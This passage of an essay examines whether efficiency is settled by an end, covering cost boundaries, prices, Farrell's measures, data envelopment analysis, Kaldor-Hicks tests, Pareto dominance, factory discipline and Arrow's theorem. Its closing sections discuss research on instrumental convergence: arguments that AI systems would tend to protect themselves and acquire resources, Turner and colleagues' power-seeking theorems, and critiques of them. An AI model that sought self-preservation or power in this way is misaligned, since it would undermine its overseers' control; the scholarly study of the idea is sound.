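A defender of Ellul could reply that none of these boundaries is an extra choice. If the end is really given, everything that affects it counts and nothing else does. Analysts stop at the meter or the data-centre wall only because they don't know enough to go further. *Energy-Efficiency Measurement*, a page from the US Energy Information Administration, gives this some support. The agency held that the right indicator depends on the policy's objective, so a government concerned with the environment would measure carbon emissions.

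The reply is right about many cases. When farmers turn cropland over to fuel, others may clear forest to grow the missing food. Kammen and colleagues warned that the resulting emissions could exceed those of the fossil fuel replaced, and that most models ignored them or treated them too simply. They also thought the usual credit for co-products was too high, because it assumes that each tonne of feed from a distillery replaces a tonne from elsewhere, when extra supply can also increase consumption. Someone who wants to lower global emissions but leaves out the cleared forest makes a mistake by his own standard. Kammen and colleagues had no accepted method for calculating its size, but that is a lack of knowledge, as the defender says.

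They separated the question of how biofuels change the world's energy supply from the question of how much of the world's emissions to attribute to each unit of biofuel. Full knowledge would answer the first but may not answer the second. Suppose a distillery uses 100 units of energy, and ethanol makes up half of its output by weight and 80 per cent by sales. The ethanol's share of the energy is 50 units if divided by weight and 80 if divided by sales, and no further measurement of the distillery will show which rule is correct.

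The defender can answer that nobody needs the share, because a government deciding whether to build the distillery should compare the world with it to the world without it. This is a good answer, but accepting it means giving up the figures per litre or per prompt that people usually quote as efficiencies.

The defender has more trouble with the workshop. Its end is 1,000 usable parts, and smoke over the next town does not reduce their number or quality. By his rule the smoke does not count, however much the owner learns about it, unless the owner also wants to spare the town. The defender could write this into the end, as "1,000 parts at the least cost to everyone", and the boundary would follow from it. But somebody has to choose "everyone" over "the firm", which is the same choice that drawing the boundary seemed to involve.

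An official who wants to limit climate damage at the least cost faces this choice on a larger scale. Counting damage worldwide, instead of only in the United States, can raise the social cost of carbon about sevenfold. Even if she knew exactly how much harm each tonne of emissions would do in every country and year, and how rich people will be in 2200, she would still have to decide whether an American calculation should include a flooded farm in Bangladesh. She would also have to decide how much less to count losses in 2200 because the people bearing them are rich, and whether to count those losses less merely because they come later.

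## Prices and weights for unlike inputs

Even if everyone agrees on which costs to count and over how many years, the workshop can't add 10 hours of labour to 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If someone adds the bare numbers anyway, method A, which uses those amounts, scores 1,010, and method B, which uses 20 hours and 100 kilowatt-hours, scores 120, so B looks far more efficient. If the electricity is recorded in megawatt-hours, the scores become 11 and 20.1, so A looks more efficient. Adding the bare numbers makes an hour of labour worth one unit of electricity, whatever the size of that unit.

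The workshop therefore needs an exchange rate. Compared with B, method A saves 10 hours and uses 900 more kilowatt-hours, so it is cheaper only if an hour of labour costs more than 90 kilowatt-hours. If *w* is the hourly wage and *p* the price of a kilowatt-hour,

10*w* + 1,000*p* < 20*w* + 100*p* exactly when *w* > 90*p*.

At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, A is cheaper than B only if the wage is above $18 an hour. At the original wage of $30, A is cheaper by $120, but at $12, A costs $320 and B costs $260. Two owners with identical machines should therefore choose different methods if one is in a high-wage town and the other in a low-wage town. An owner can choose without knowing the exact exchange rate between labor and electricity. If he is sure that an hour of labor is worth between 120 and 200 kilowatt-hours, A is cheaper.

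If the methods differ in risk, comparing them also requires a rate of exchange between injuries and money. Suppose A's faster machines cause one serious hand injury in every 10,000 batches, while B's cause none. At the $30 wage, A saves $120 a batch, or $1.2 million over 10,000 batches. A is then the better method only if avoiding the injury is worth less than $1.2 million. A manager who picks A to save money is acting as if it were worth less than that, even if he says that nobody can put a price on a hand.

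### Crusoe's wood

In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins explained why such rates do not come from engineering. He imagined Robinson Crusoe with a limited stock of wood. If Crusoe wants the wood only for a fire of a given size, he only needs to know how to make fires. If he also wants a fence, he has to decide how much wood to put into each, and no skill in making fires or building fences will tell him. Following the economist Hans Mayer, Robbins called a problem technical when there is one end and many means, and economic when there are many ends and many means.

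By this definition the workshop's problem is not purely technical, even though the owner has asked only for 1,000 parts, because hours and kilowatt-hours count as costs only because they have other uses. If he had already paid his workers for the day and had nothing else for them to do, and could neither sell nor save the electricity, methods A and B would be equally good. If the workers could mend the roof instead, the ranking would depend partly on how much he wants it mended. So Ellul's fallback claim, that naming the result settles the method, holds for Crusoe only while the fire is the one thing he wants.

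Robbins wrote, "Technique merely prescribes certain limits within which choice may operate." His example was motor oil made from coal. Firms could produce it quite easily in 1932, but not at a profit, because the labour and equipment could make other things that buyers valued more.

### Waste and the wrong mix

In 1957 the Cambridge economist Michael Farrell separated the part of efficiency that depends on prices from the part that does not. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) summarises his distinction by calling a business technically efficient if it avoids wasting resources, and allocatively efficient if it uses them in the right mix given their relative prices. Farrell combined the two into a measure of cost efficiency.

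For example, method C takes 22 hours and 1,100 kilowatt-hours. The workshop could instead make 643 of the parts by method A and 357 by method B, which would take about 13.6 hours and 679 kilowatt-hours. That is 62 per cent of what C uses of each input, so C's technical efficiency is 62 per cent. At the original prices, this combination costs $543, while the cheapest method, A, costs $500, so C's allocative efficiency is 92 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a cost efficiency of 57 per cent, which equals A's $500 divided by C's $880.

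If the wage falls to $12, C's technical efficiency is still 62 per cent, but B becomes the cheapest method and C's allocative efficiency falls to 87 per cent. Methods A and B are both 100 per cent technically efficient at any prices. Farrell's price-free measure can reject C, then, but it can't choose between A and B. (Even the 62 per cent assumes that the workshop wants to cut both inputs in the same proportion. If it cared only about labour, it would notice that A needs 10 hours to C's 22, and give C 45 per cent.)

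A wasteful business can also spend less than a technically efficient one. At the original prices, a workshop that used method A with 10 per cent too much of every input would spend $550, while a workshop that used B without any waste would spend $620. *Efficiency Measures*, a textbook chapter, compares this to running at a moderate speed in the right direction instead of at full speed off course.

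### The best weights for every school

Public services often have no market prices for what they produce. In *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) wanted to compare schools in Follow Through, an American federal programme. Their suggested outputs included arithmetic scores, tests of pupils' attitudes, and whether pupils could tread water and turn over in a swimming pool. Nobody sells these separately, so the paper proposed a method, now known as data envelopment analysis, that calculates the weights from the schools' own results.

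For each school in turn, the analyst chooses weights *u* for the outputs *y* and weights *v* for the inputs *x* to make this ratio as large as possible:

(*u*₁*y*₁ + *u*₂*y*₂ + …) / (*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + …)

No weight may be negative, and no school may score above 1 when the analyst applies the same weights to all of them. Within these limits, each school gets what Charnes and colleagues call "the most favorable weighting". The four invented schools below have the same number of pupils and teacher hours.

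| School | Arithmetic | Attitudes | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 20 | 100% |
| East | 70 | 60 | 100% |
| South | 30 | 80 | 100% |
| West | 65 | 50 | 90% |

North reaches 100 per cent if only arithmetic counts, South if only attitudes count, and East if both count equally. The best weights for West count arithmetic twice as much as attitudes, which gives West 180 points, but North and East then have 200. If the analyst adds a swimming test and West comes first, West also reaches 100 per cent if only swimming counts. Any school that beats the rest at one thing counts as efficient, so an analyst with many tests and few schools will find hardly any inefficient ones.

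The scores also can't be used to rank the schools. West is the only school with a score below 100 per cent, but with equal weights it has 115 points, more than the 110 each for North and South.

Charnes and colleagues call their weights "objectively determined". The calculation is objective, but it scores each school with the weights that favour that school most. A low score is therefore hard to dispute, since the head of West can't blame the weights. A high score is much weaker evidence of efficiency, and a ministry with money for only one school would still have to decide how many points for attitudes are worth a point for arithmetic.

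### What money measures

When goods have prices, economists usually use those prices as the weights. Heyne defended this in his Econlib entry, arguing that every concept of efficiency needs some measure of value and that money lets us compare many people's valuations. For example, the owner of a corner lot can sell to the highest bidder without asking the whole town whether it would prefer a florist or a petrol station.

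Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which Heyne recommended, gives a further reason. Knowledge of what resources can do is scattered among millions of people, and no planner could collect it all. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers use less of it without having to know which happened. Likewise, the workshop's owner can learn from the price of electricity roughly how much other people want it, without knowing their plans. Prices are therefore an answer to Robbins's problem of many ends, at least where people trade the resource and its price covers the harm of producing it.

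But prices reflect only the wishes of people who can pay. Heyne accepted this, and illustrated his view with a mountain in Pennsylvania where hunters used to shoot hawks. In the 1930s people who valued the birds bought it and made it a sanctuary. Heyne concluded that a sanctuary was the most efficient use, because that use was worth the most money. If the hunters had been rich enough to outbid the buyers, he would have had to conclude that shooting hawks was the most efficient use, even if everyone cared about hawks just as much.

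Critics give the example of a wealthy dowager who wants to wash her diamonds in milk and outbids a hungry infant's mother for it. Heyne called this strained, because markets almost always supply milk to both, and added that efficiency is not the highest good in life. His reply is a reasonable defence of markets as a way of getting milk to infants, but it gives no reason to think that the dowager's use of the milk is worth more in any sense except that she would pay more for it.

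Prices also depend on who holds which rights. In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Ronald Coase pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other. For example, silencing a noisy workshop helps its neighbour but harms its owner. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on the arrangement that produced the most value, whichever of them the law favoured.

Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will settle on the same method whichever of them holds the legal right. This works if each side values the right equally whether or not they already hold it. Suppose quieter machinery would cost a machine owner $60 a week. His neighbour could afford to pay at most $40 a week for quiet, but she would not give it up for less than $90. If the owner has a right to make noise, she can't offer enough to stop him, and he keeps the noisy machines. If she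 has a right to quiet, he will spend $60 on quieter machinery rather than pay her $90. Either method can be the cheaper one, depending on the law, so an official who asks which law is more efficient will get an answer that favours whichever law he started from. Coase also stressed that bargaining usually costs something, and then the law can decide the outcome even when the valuations are fixed.

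### Winners who could pay

A reform that affects a whole country raises the same difficulty, because some people gain and others lose. The British economist Hicks (1939) wrote in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that economists cannot add up people's satisfactions without weighting them, and that they have no good reason to prefer one set of weights, including equal weights, to any other.

Hicks thought his colleague Nicholas Kaldor had found a way round this. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. He argued that an economist needs to show only that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Whether they should actually pay was, in his view, a political question. Economists now call his criterion the Kaldor-Hicks test.

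If Adam gains $100 from a reform that costs Eve $60, and he pays her $70, both are better off and nobody has to compare his gain with her loss. But if Adam keeps the money, Eve is $60 poorer. Calling the reform efficient anyway means counting a dollar to her as equal to a dollar to him, and Hicks had said there was no special reason to choose equal weights. *Welfare Economics* (2023), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, records the complaint that the compensation test brought comparisons between people "in through the back door". Hicks himself was uneasy about uncompensated losses. He wrote that past reforms had left "a roll of victims", and urged economists to consider each reform together with a plan to compensate the losers.

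In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can also give contradictory results. Suppose a valley can grow more vines or more wheat. Adam thinks a loaf is worth two bottles of wine, while Eve thinks a bottle is worth two loaves.

| Plan | Adam gets | Eve gets |
|---|---|---|
| Vines | 10 loaves, 15 bottles | 5 bottles |
| Wheat | 5 loaves | 15 loaves, 10 bottles |

A switch from vines to wheat benefits Eve and hurts Adam. But if she gave him all her bread, he would have 20 loaves, which he prefers to his share under vines (worth 17.5 loaves to him), and she would have 10 bottles instead of 5. So the switch passes the test. If the valley already grows wheat, a switch to vines benefits Adam, who could give Eve all his wine. She would then have 20 bottles, which she prefers to her share under wheat (worth 17.5 bottles to her), and he would have 10 loaves instead of 5, so this switch passes too.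 In both directions, the test compares the new harvest, shared out as well as possible, with the old harvest as Adam and Eve actually shared it.

Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. By this rule neither plan beats the other. But if Adam got all the bread under the wheat plan and Eve all the wine, the wheat plan would beat the vine plan, although the harvest would be no bigger. Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that the result should not depend on one way of sharing the goods, and wanted economists to compare all the possible ways of sharing them.

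This matters more for larger changes. Allan Feldman's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that no contradiction arises if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies normally assume. That assumption is safe for a workshop choosing between A and B, since its choice will hardly affect wages or the price of electricity. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes the legal scholar Richard Markovits as claiming that the paradox "invalidates" the test, which is too sweeping for decisions of this size. But repealing the Corn Laws was meant to change the price of bread, so Kaldor's own example is the kind of case where the test is least reliable.

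In *The Myth of Efficiency* (1979), the American economist Murray Rothbard argued that social efficiency is meaningless because people's ends conflict. If one group wants to force everybody to wear the same shapeless blue garment, its members will want the policy carried out efficiently, while people who hate the idea will want it bungled as much as possible. He also argued that economists cannot add up people's costs, because a person's cost is the value to her of the best alternative she gives up, which nobody else can observe. He concluded that ethics has to come before efficiency.

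Rothbard went further and denied that even one person's actions can be efficient, since that would require perfect knowledge of the future. This standard is too strict, because the owner can know that A costs him less than B today without knowing what machines someone will invent next year. He can also add his wage bill to his electricity bill, since he pays both himself. Rothbard's argument is stronger when an economist subtracts the neighbour's lost sleep from the owner's savings and reports the difference as a gain to society.

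## When one method is better on every count

The workshop can reject method C whatever an hour of labour is worth, because C uses more labour and more electricity than either A or B. C takes 22 hours and 1,100 kilowatt-hours, A takes 10 hours and 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and B takes 20 hours and 100 kilowatt-hours. At an hourly wage *w* and a price *p* per kilowatt-hour, C costs 12*w* + 100*p* more than A and 2*w* + 1,000*p* more than B, and both amounts are positive whenever *w* and *p* are.

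Economists would say that A and B each Pareto-dominate C. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who applied the idea to people rather than machines and counted a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses.

Dominance doesn't depend on money or on adding labour and energy together. Any rule that always ranks a method higher for using less labour and less energy will put C last, even the one that adds up the bare numbers.

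This is the best partial answer a defender of Ellul has. Two owners who disagree completely about how much labour and energy matter will both reject C, just as they would agree that four is greater than three, but they may still disagree about A and B. To show that one method is determinately the most efficient, the defender needs a method that dominates all its rivals, and the workshop doesn't have one.

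### A column for injuries

Suppose the owner finds that A's machines injure three people a year, B's injure two and C's injure nobody. A and B no longer dominate C.

C, previously the worst method at any prices, may now be the best of the three. If the workshop makes 250 batches a year at the original prices, A costs $125,000, B costs $155,000 and C costs $220,000. A is the best method if avoiding an injury is worth less than $30,000, B is the best if it is worth between $30,000 and $32,500, and C is the best if it is worth more than that.

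Adding a criterion can remove one method's dominance over another in this way, but it can't reverse it. A will still need fewer hours than C however many criteria the owner adds, so C can't become at least as good as A on every count. C could dominate A only if the owner stopped counting both hours and energy.

Splitting a criterion can have the same effect as adding one. Suppose a skilled toolmaker has to do all 10 of A's hours, 8 of B's 20 and 4 of C's 22, and labourers can do the rest. If the owner counts toolmakers' and labourers' time separately, C is no longer dominated, even without the accident book, because it needs the least of the toolmaker's time. By adding all the hours together, he had counted an hour of the toolmaker's work the same as an hour of a labourer's.

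Anyone can abuse the choice of criteria by adding more until every method is best at something, so each criterion needs a reason, like the rest of the specification. Injuries are easy to justify including, because hardly anyone would say that they don't matter. Other omissions are harder to notice in advance. For example, the towns that fitted LEDs in their traffic signals didn't consider whether the new lights would melt snow.

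### How soon dominance runs out

Suppose we pick two methods at random, and how well a method does on one criterion is independent of how well it does on the others. Whichever method is better on the first criterion has an even chance of being better on each of the rest, so with *d* criteria the chance that one method is better on all of them is 2^(1−*d*).

| Criteria | Chance that one of two methods dominates the other | Expected number of undominated methods among 100 |
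|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 14 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 28 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 44 |

The 5 in the last column comes from ranking the 100 methods from best to worst on the first criterion. Only a higher-ranked method can dominate a given one, so the tenth method is undominated if it beats all nine above it on the second criterion, which has a probability of one in ten. Adding the corresponding probabilities for all 100 methods gives an expected 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, undominated methods. With three criteria, the tenth method is undominated if none of the nine above it beats it on both of the other two, and adding those probabilities for all 100 methods gives about 14.3.

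A buyer who cares about two things can rule out about 95 of 100 methods without setting any weights, but one who cares about five can rule out only 56.

Criteria are often correlated. A better bearing may save energy and reduce wear and noise. If the scores follow bell curves and every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.8, the chance that one of two methods dominates the other rises from 50 to about 80 per cent with two criteria, and from 25 to about 69 per cent with three. But correlations can also be negative, and with two criteria and a correlation of −0.8, the chance falls to about 20 per cent.

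Negative correlations are likely among the methods people argue about, because somebody has usually already discarded the methods that are worse on every count. No dealer would try to sell C to a buyer who cared only about labour and energy. The machines still on sale tend to be good at one thing because they are worse at another. Dominance is therefore more likely when a new invention is compared with the methods it might replace.

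### Did the factory give more for the same?

The early factory looks like a good candidate for a method that is better on every count. Before the Industrial Revolution, many English merchants handed out wool or cotton to people who spun and wove it at home, at their own pace, for a fixed payment per piece. Factories eventually replaced most of this work, and the usual explanation is that they were more efficient.

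The American economist Stephen Marglin disagreed. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), he counted a method as technologically superior only if it produced more output from the same inputs, and he counted the workers' effort as an input. This amounts to a test of dominance, and he thought the early factory failed it. In his view, discipline brought "a larger output in return for a greater input of labour", and watching workers to stop them stealing yarn changed only who got the yarn.

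His best evidence comes from factories that had no new machines, so whatever their owners gained did not come from better equipment. Wool spinners used the same basic machine, the spinning jenny, in factories and in cottages well into the nineteenth century. Employers also gathered handloom weavers into sheds, a few of which held 150 looms or more, but there is no sign that these looms differed from the ones weavers used at home. The Yorkshire manufacturer Benjamin Gott never used power in his spinning or weaving rooms in 25 years, and apparently made a satisfactory profit.

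Marglin also inferred that Richard Arkwright succeeded because he was better at disciplining workers, not because he had a better machine. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt had built a spinning machine much like Arkwright's water frame decades earlier, and had failed. A Northampton mill that used their machine in 1743 seldom had enough workers to run five frames. This is weaker evidence, because no model of the earlier machine survives, so nobody can check how well it spun.

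In *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986), the historian David Landes replied that machines were what mattered. He began by asking why workers didn't hire the machines and expertise themselves if employers made so much money. According to *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Berg 1988), Landes accepted that employers wanted control over their workers. But work at home was so cheap that only powered machinery could beat it. Early mills relied partly on forced labour, but Landes thought they would have made money without it, because carding machines, water frames and spinning mules were so much more productive than hand work.

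If the gap was that large, the machines may well have passed Marglin's test even with effort counted, but this does not show that the factory passed it. Berg points out that Arkwright's water frame of 1769 was a small machine with a handle. She quotes a description of a replica in London's Science Museum, which spins beautifully and could have worked in a cottage. Arkwright's partnership licensed the machine only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. The writer she quotes suspected that Arkwright wanted to stop people from copying it at home. So the water frame may have dominated hand spinning even though the mill did not dominate the cottage. A fair comparison of the two workplaces has to assume the same machine in both.

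Even a machine that saves on every input can fail Pareto's test, because it may leave some people worse off. Berg also quotes Ralph Mather, who complained in 1780 that Arkwright's machines, worked by a few children, did the work of ten adults. This benefited anyone buying yarn but badly hurt women who lived by spinning, unless somebody compensated them.

### Paid to give up St Monday

In *Factory Discipline* (1994), the economic historian Gregory Clark concluded that discipline contributed mainly by making people work harder. The other explanation he considered was that machines and a fine division of labour required everyone to turn up at the same time.

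Clark's *Factory Discipline* (UC Davis, 1999), a chapter written for an economics course, sets out the calculation. In the early nineteenth century, factory workers earned about 17 per cent more per unit of output than people using the same techniques at home or in unsupervised workshops, and about 60 per cent more per week. They must therefore have produced roughly a third more per week (1.60 divided by 1.17 is about 1.37). Many of those working at home or in unsupervised workshops took Monday off, a custom known as honouring St Monday, and made up some of the time later in the week.

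To estimate the value of coordination, Clark imagined two weaving mills whose workers each produce 66 hours' worth of cloth a week. One keeps strict hours. The other stays open for 79.2 hours and lets people come and go, so it needs more supervision, more heat and power, and larger stocks of unfinished work. Avoiding these extra costs saves only about 3 per cent of wages, far less than the 17 per cent premium. But a machine that turns out a third more cloth each week costs a quarter less per yard, and Clark thought this could make the premium worth paying.

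The potteries support his view. A simple pot could pass through 29 pairs of hands, so if factories imposed discipline to coordinate work, the potteries should have imposed plenty of it. But they used little expensive machinery, and a factory inspector reported in 1908 that their workers had hardly any supervision.

The same chapter describes an early twentieth-century experiment in which eight workers on piece rates worked fixed hours and had to keep silent on alternate days. They produced 7.6 per cent more on the silent days but greatly disliked them. Silence dominates talking if the manager counts only output and hours, but not if he also counts effort or the pleasure of conversation.

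Clark's figures therefore support Marglin's narrower claim that factory discipline produced more cloth by getting more work out of people. Workers wanted extra pay for putting up with it. But the figures count against his claim that employers introduced discipline to take a larger share at the workers' expense. Manchester alone had 182 cotton mills in 1838, so an unhappy weaver could try many other employers. In Clark's view, workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder" because they lacked the self-control to earn as much on their own.

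The last step is the weakest. The UC Davis chapter admits that it is speculation, and that sensible workers could have matched the factory's output by agreeing to a weekly quota while keeping their freedom. The step also makes effort hard to value, because the weaver would rather stay in bed on Monday but by Saturday would rather have the extra 60 per cent. Clark gives priority to the Saturday preference.

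Clark (1984), in *Authority and Efficiency*, had already noticed something similar about managers' growing control over production in the late nineteenth century. Radical and conventional historians disagreed about whether this control was efficient, but seemed to disagree about few of the facts. The dispute over the handloom sheds looks like the same kind. Landes and Marglin could agree on all the facts about looms and wages and still disagree about whether a weaver's fatigue counts against a method's efficiency.

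### Letting the criteria vote

When no method dominates, one way to combine the criteria without weights is to compare the methods in pairs and choose the one that beats each of the others on a majority of criteria. In the workshop, the methods rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on hours; B, A, C on energy; and C, B, A on injuries. B beats A on energy and injuries, and beats C on hours and energy, so B wins.

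But giving each criterion one vote already weights them. If the owner also counts how many days a batch takes, A may come first again because it needs the fewest hours of labour. A and B would then tie at two votes each, because he would have unintentionally given labour an extra vote.

Majority comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose three pumps rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on price; Y, Z, X on safety; and Z, X, Y on durability. X beats Y on price and durability, Y beats Z on price and safety, and Z beats X on safety and durability. Whichever pump the buyer picks, another is better on two of the three criteria.

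A points system avoids the circle, but a salesman could choose the winner by adding a machine that nobody should buy. Suppose the workshop counts only hours and energy, and gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. If A and B compete with C, they tie at three points each. If a useless machine that takes 15 hours and 1,200 kilowatt-hours replaces C, A still gets three points, but B gets only two. If the replacement is instead a useless machine that takes 25 hours and 500 kilowatt-hours, B wins by three points to two.

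In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every system of this kind has some such fault. He was writing about voters, but the same proof applies to criteria. It concerns rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more options into one consistent overall ranking. If every criterion ranks one option above another, the overall ranking must do so too, and the order of any two options must depend only on how the criteria rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which a single criterion decides the order of any two options it doesn't rank as tied. The workshop could rank its methods by hours and use the other criteria only to break ties, but that would hardly be combining them.

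The engineer George Hazelrigg (1996) applied the theorem to his own field in *The Implications of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem on Approaches to Optimal Engineering Design*. He criticised the practice of designing a product to satisfy its customers as a group. He argued that the group may have no consistent ranking of the possible designs, so there may be nothing for the engineers to optimise. His argument is about different people's preferences, but the same problem seems to arise for a single engineer who has several criteria.

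Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson (1999) replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies only indirectly to such an engineer. Arrow's rules use only rankings, whereas an engineer knows how much better one design is than another, such as whether it saves one kilowatt-hour or 900. She can also compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another, which is much harder to do between voters. Scott and Antonsson are right, but an engineer who judges that saving 900 kilowatt-hours is worth more than 10 hours of work has set an exchange rate between energy and labor.

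Knowing the size of each difference isn't enough without a way to compare differences across criteria. Engineers often rescale every criterion so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0, and then add up the scores. With only A and B on the list, each totals 1. If C is added, A totals 1.10 and B totals 1.17, so B moves ahead of A because of a machine that both of them dominate.

Multiplying the inputs works better. Hours times kilowatt-hours gives 10,000 for A and 2,000 for B, and B's figure is a fifth of A's whatever the units and whatever else is on the list. But under this rule, halving the hours counts exactly as much as halving the energy. An owner who cares much more about labour could again choose a weight, this time as an exponent. Multiplying the energy by the fourth power of the hours gives 10 million for A and 16 million for B, so A would win.

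Scientists face a similar problem when they choose between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that they look for accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that there are many acceptable ways to combine these criteria. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) pointed out that Arrow's theorem suggests there are none. His way out, which he took from the economist Amartya Sen, is also to use more information than rankings.

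A precise end sometimes determines how much weight to give each criterion. Statisticians have to balance a model's fit to the data against its number of adjustable parameters. Under Akaike's criterion, an extra parameter is worth having if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than 1. Under Schwarz's, with 1,000 observations, it has to raise it by about 3.5. Akaike's criterion is meant to find the model that will best predict new data, and Schwarz's the one that is most probably true. A statistician who knows which of these she wants doesn't have to invent a weight. This example supports Ellul's side, although few ends are as exact as hers.

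Michael Morreau (2015) made a different objection to Okasha. Arrow wanted a rule that could handle every possible set of rankings, but a theory's simplicity doesn't change from one occasion to the next. The workshop's figures are fixed too, so the owner doesn't need a rule for every imaginable set of machines. He can hold his vote on hours, energy and injuries, and it will rank B first, A second and C third, without a cycle. But at the original prices, B is the best method only if avoiding an injury is worth between $30,000 and $32,500, and the vote didn't take that value into account.

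## Means that serve almost any end

The workshop's owner could choose a machine before he knows what he wants his profits for. At the original prices, method A costs $120 less per batch than method B, and he can spend that $120 on a holiday, a new roof or a gift to his church. A uses 900 more kilowatt-hours, but if he turns out to need electricity, he can buy that much for $180 out of the $300 he saved on labour and still have $120 left. As long as money can buy what he wants, he can get more of it by choosing A.

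A second way to rank methods without choosing an end is to compare how much each leaves its user of the resources that help with very many ends, such as energy, money and information. If one method leaves more of these, perhaps it is better whatever the user is aiming at. This comparison can work even where neither method dominates the other.

The owner's reasoning depends on being able to buy and sell freely at those prices. If the state rations electricity, he can't buy back what A used. Electricity and labour are both useful for almost anything, which doesn't help him choose between them.

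### Goods that everyone is supposed to want

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls wanted to compare people's shares of what society produces without judging whose way of life was best. He compared their primary goods, which he thought a rational person wants whatever else she wants. These goods were rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

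Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods don't serve every way of life equally well. Money does more for a collector of paintings than for someone who wants to live in a community without private property. Rawls later presented the list as what people need to be free and equal citizens, which based it on an ideal of citizenship instead of on what everybody happens to want. He also had to compare people who have more liberty with people who have more income, and he did so by giving the basic liberties priority, which is a judgment about what matters more.

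The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) drew up a similar list and called such aims convergent, because achieving them would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". For example, a machine that calculates the digits of pi and one that makes paperclips both need electricity.

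### Three outcomes against one

Bostrom's claim was informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove something like it by counting options.

In the simplest case, a traveller can take a path to a choice of three outcomes or a path to only one. We don't know how much the traveller values any of them, so we treat the four values as independent draws from one distribution, with no ties. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best. The first path leads to three of the four, so it is best with probability 3/4. With nine outcomes against one, the probability is 9/10.

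The exact distribution doesn't matter. Take any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. The 10 falls on the single-outcome path in 6 of them, so the other path is best in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any set of values, reshuffle it in every possible way, and count how many arrangements favour each path.

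"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" models agents that move between a finite number of states, collect a reward in each, and choose the route with the greatest total reward. Roughly, if one action makes available a copy of every option that another action does, plus more, then most ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states favour the first action. A related result applies to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost is stuck with the final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Dying at once is therefore a mistake for most ways of attaching rewards to situations, even though few of those rewards resemble the game's real score.

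The Pac-Man result applies to an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run. An agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from options that lie further on. Turner and colleagues give an example of a fork where such an agent is equally likely to prefer either branch, although one leads to more options later. The result therefore depends on a time frame that must be chosen beforehand.

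### How many outcomes are there?

The count also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down for ever, and most reshufflings favour the rooms. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replaces the single shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reshufflings favour going there.

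A sensible agent might value all the states in Dreamland about equally and so treat them as one. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it means the number of states was never a reliable guide.

The simple case has the same weakness. Suppose the single outcome on the second path is a quiet retirement, and we list it as five outcomes, one for each armchair the traveller might sit in. If her values for the armchairs are independent, the probability that the first path is best falls to 3/8. If she doesn't care which one she sits in, it is still 3/4. We can't decide how many outcomes to count without knowing something about what she wants, and the counting was supposed to make that unnecessary.

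Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by reshuffling the agent's values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he is as likely to rob her as to help her. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, a crime has the highest value in three-quarters of the reshufflings, but he is no more likely to commit one.

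Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They write that some reward functions may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. Their count is a better guide for someone who has no information about the ends, such as a person packing for a destination that somebody else will choose.

Having more options is also different from having more resources or a longer life. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes that an agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires and asks what it would probably choose. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, a bias in many cases towards keeping its present desires, and a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. In one of his examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian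 roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so, other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably pull it. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires as well, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

### When one menu contains the other

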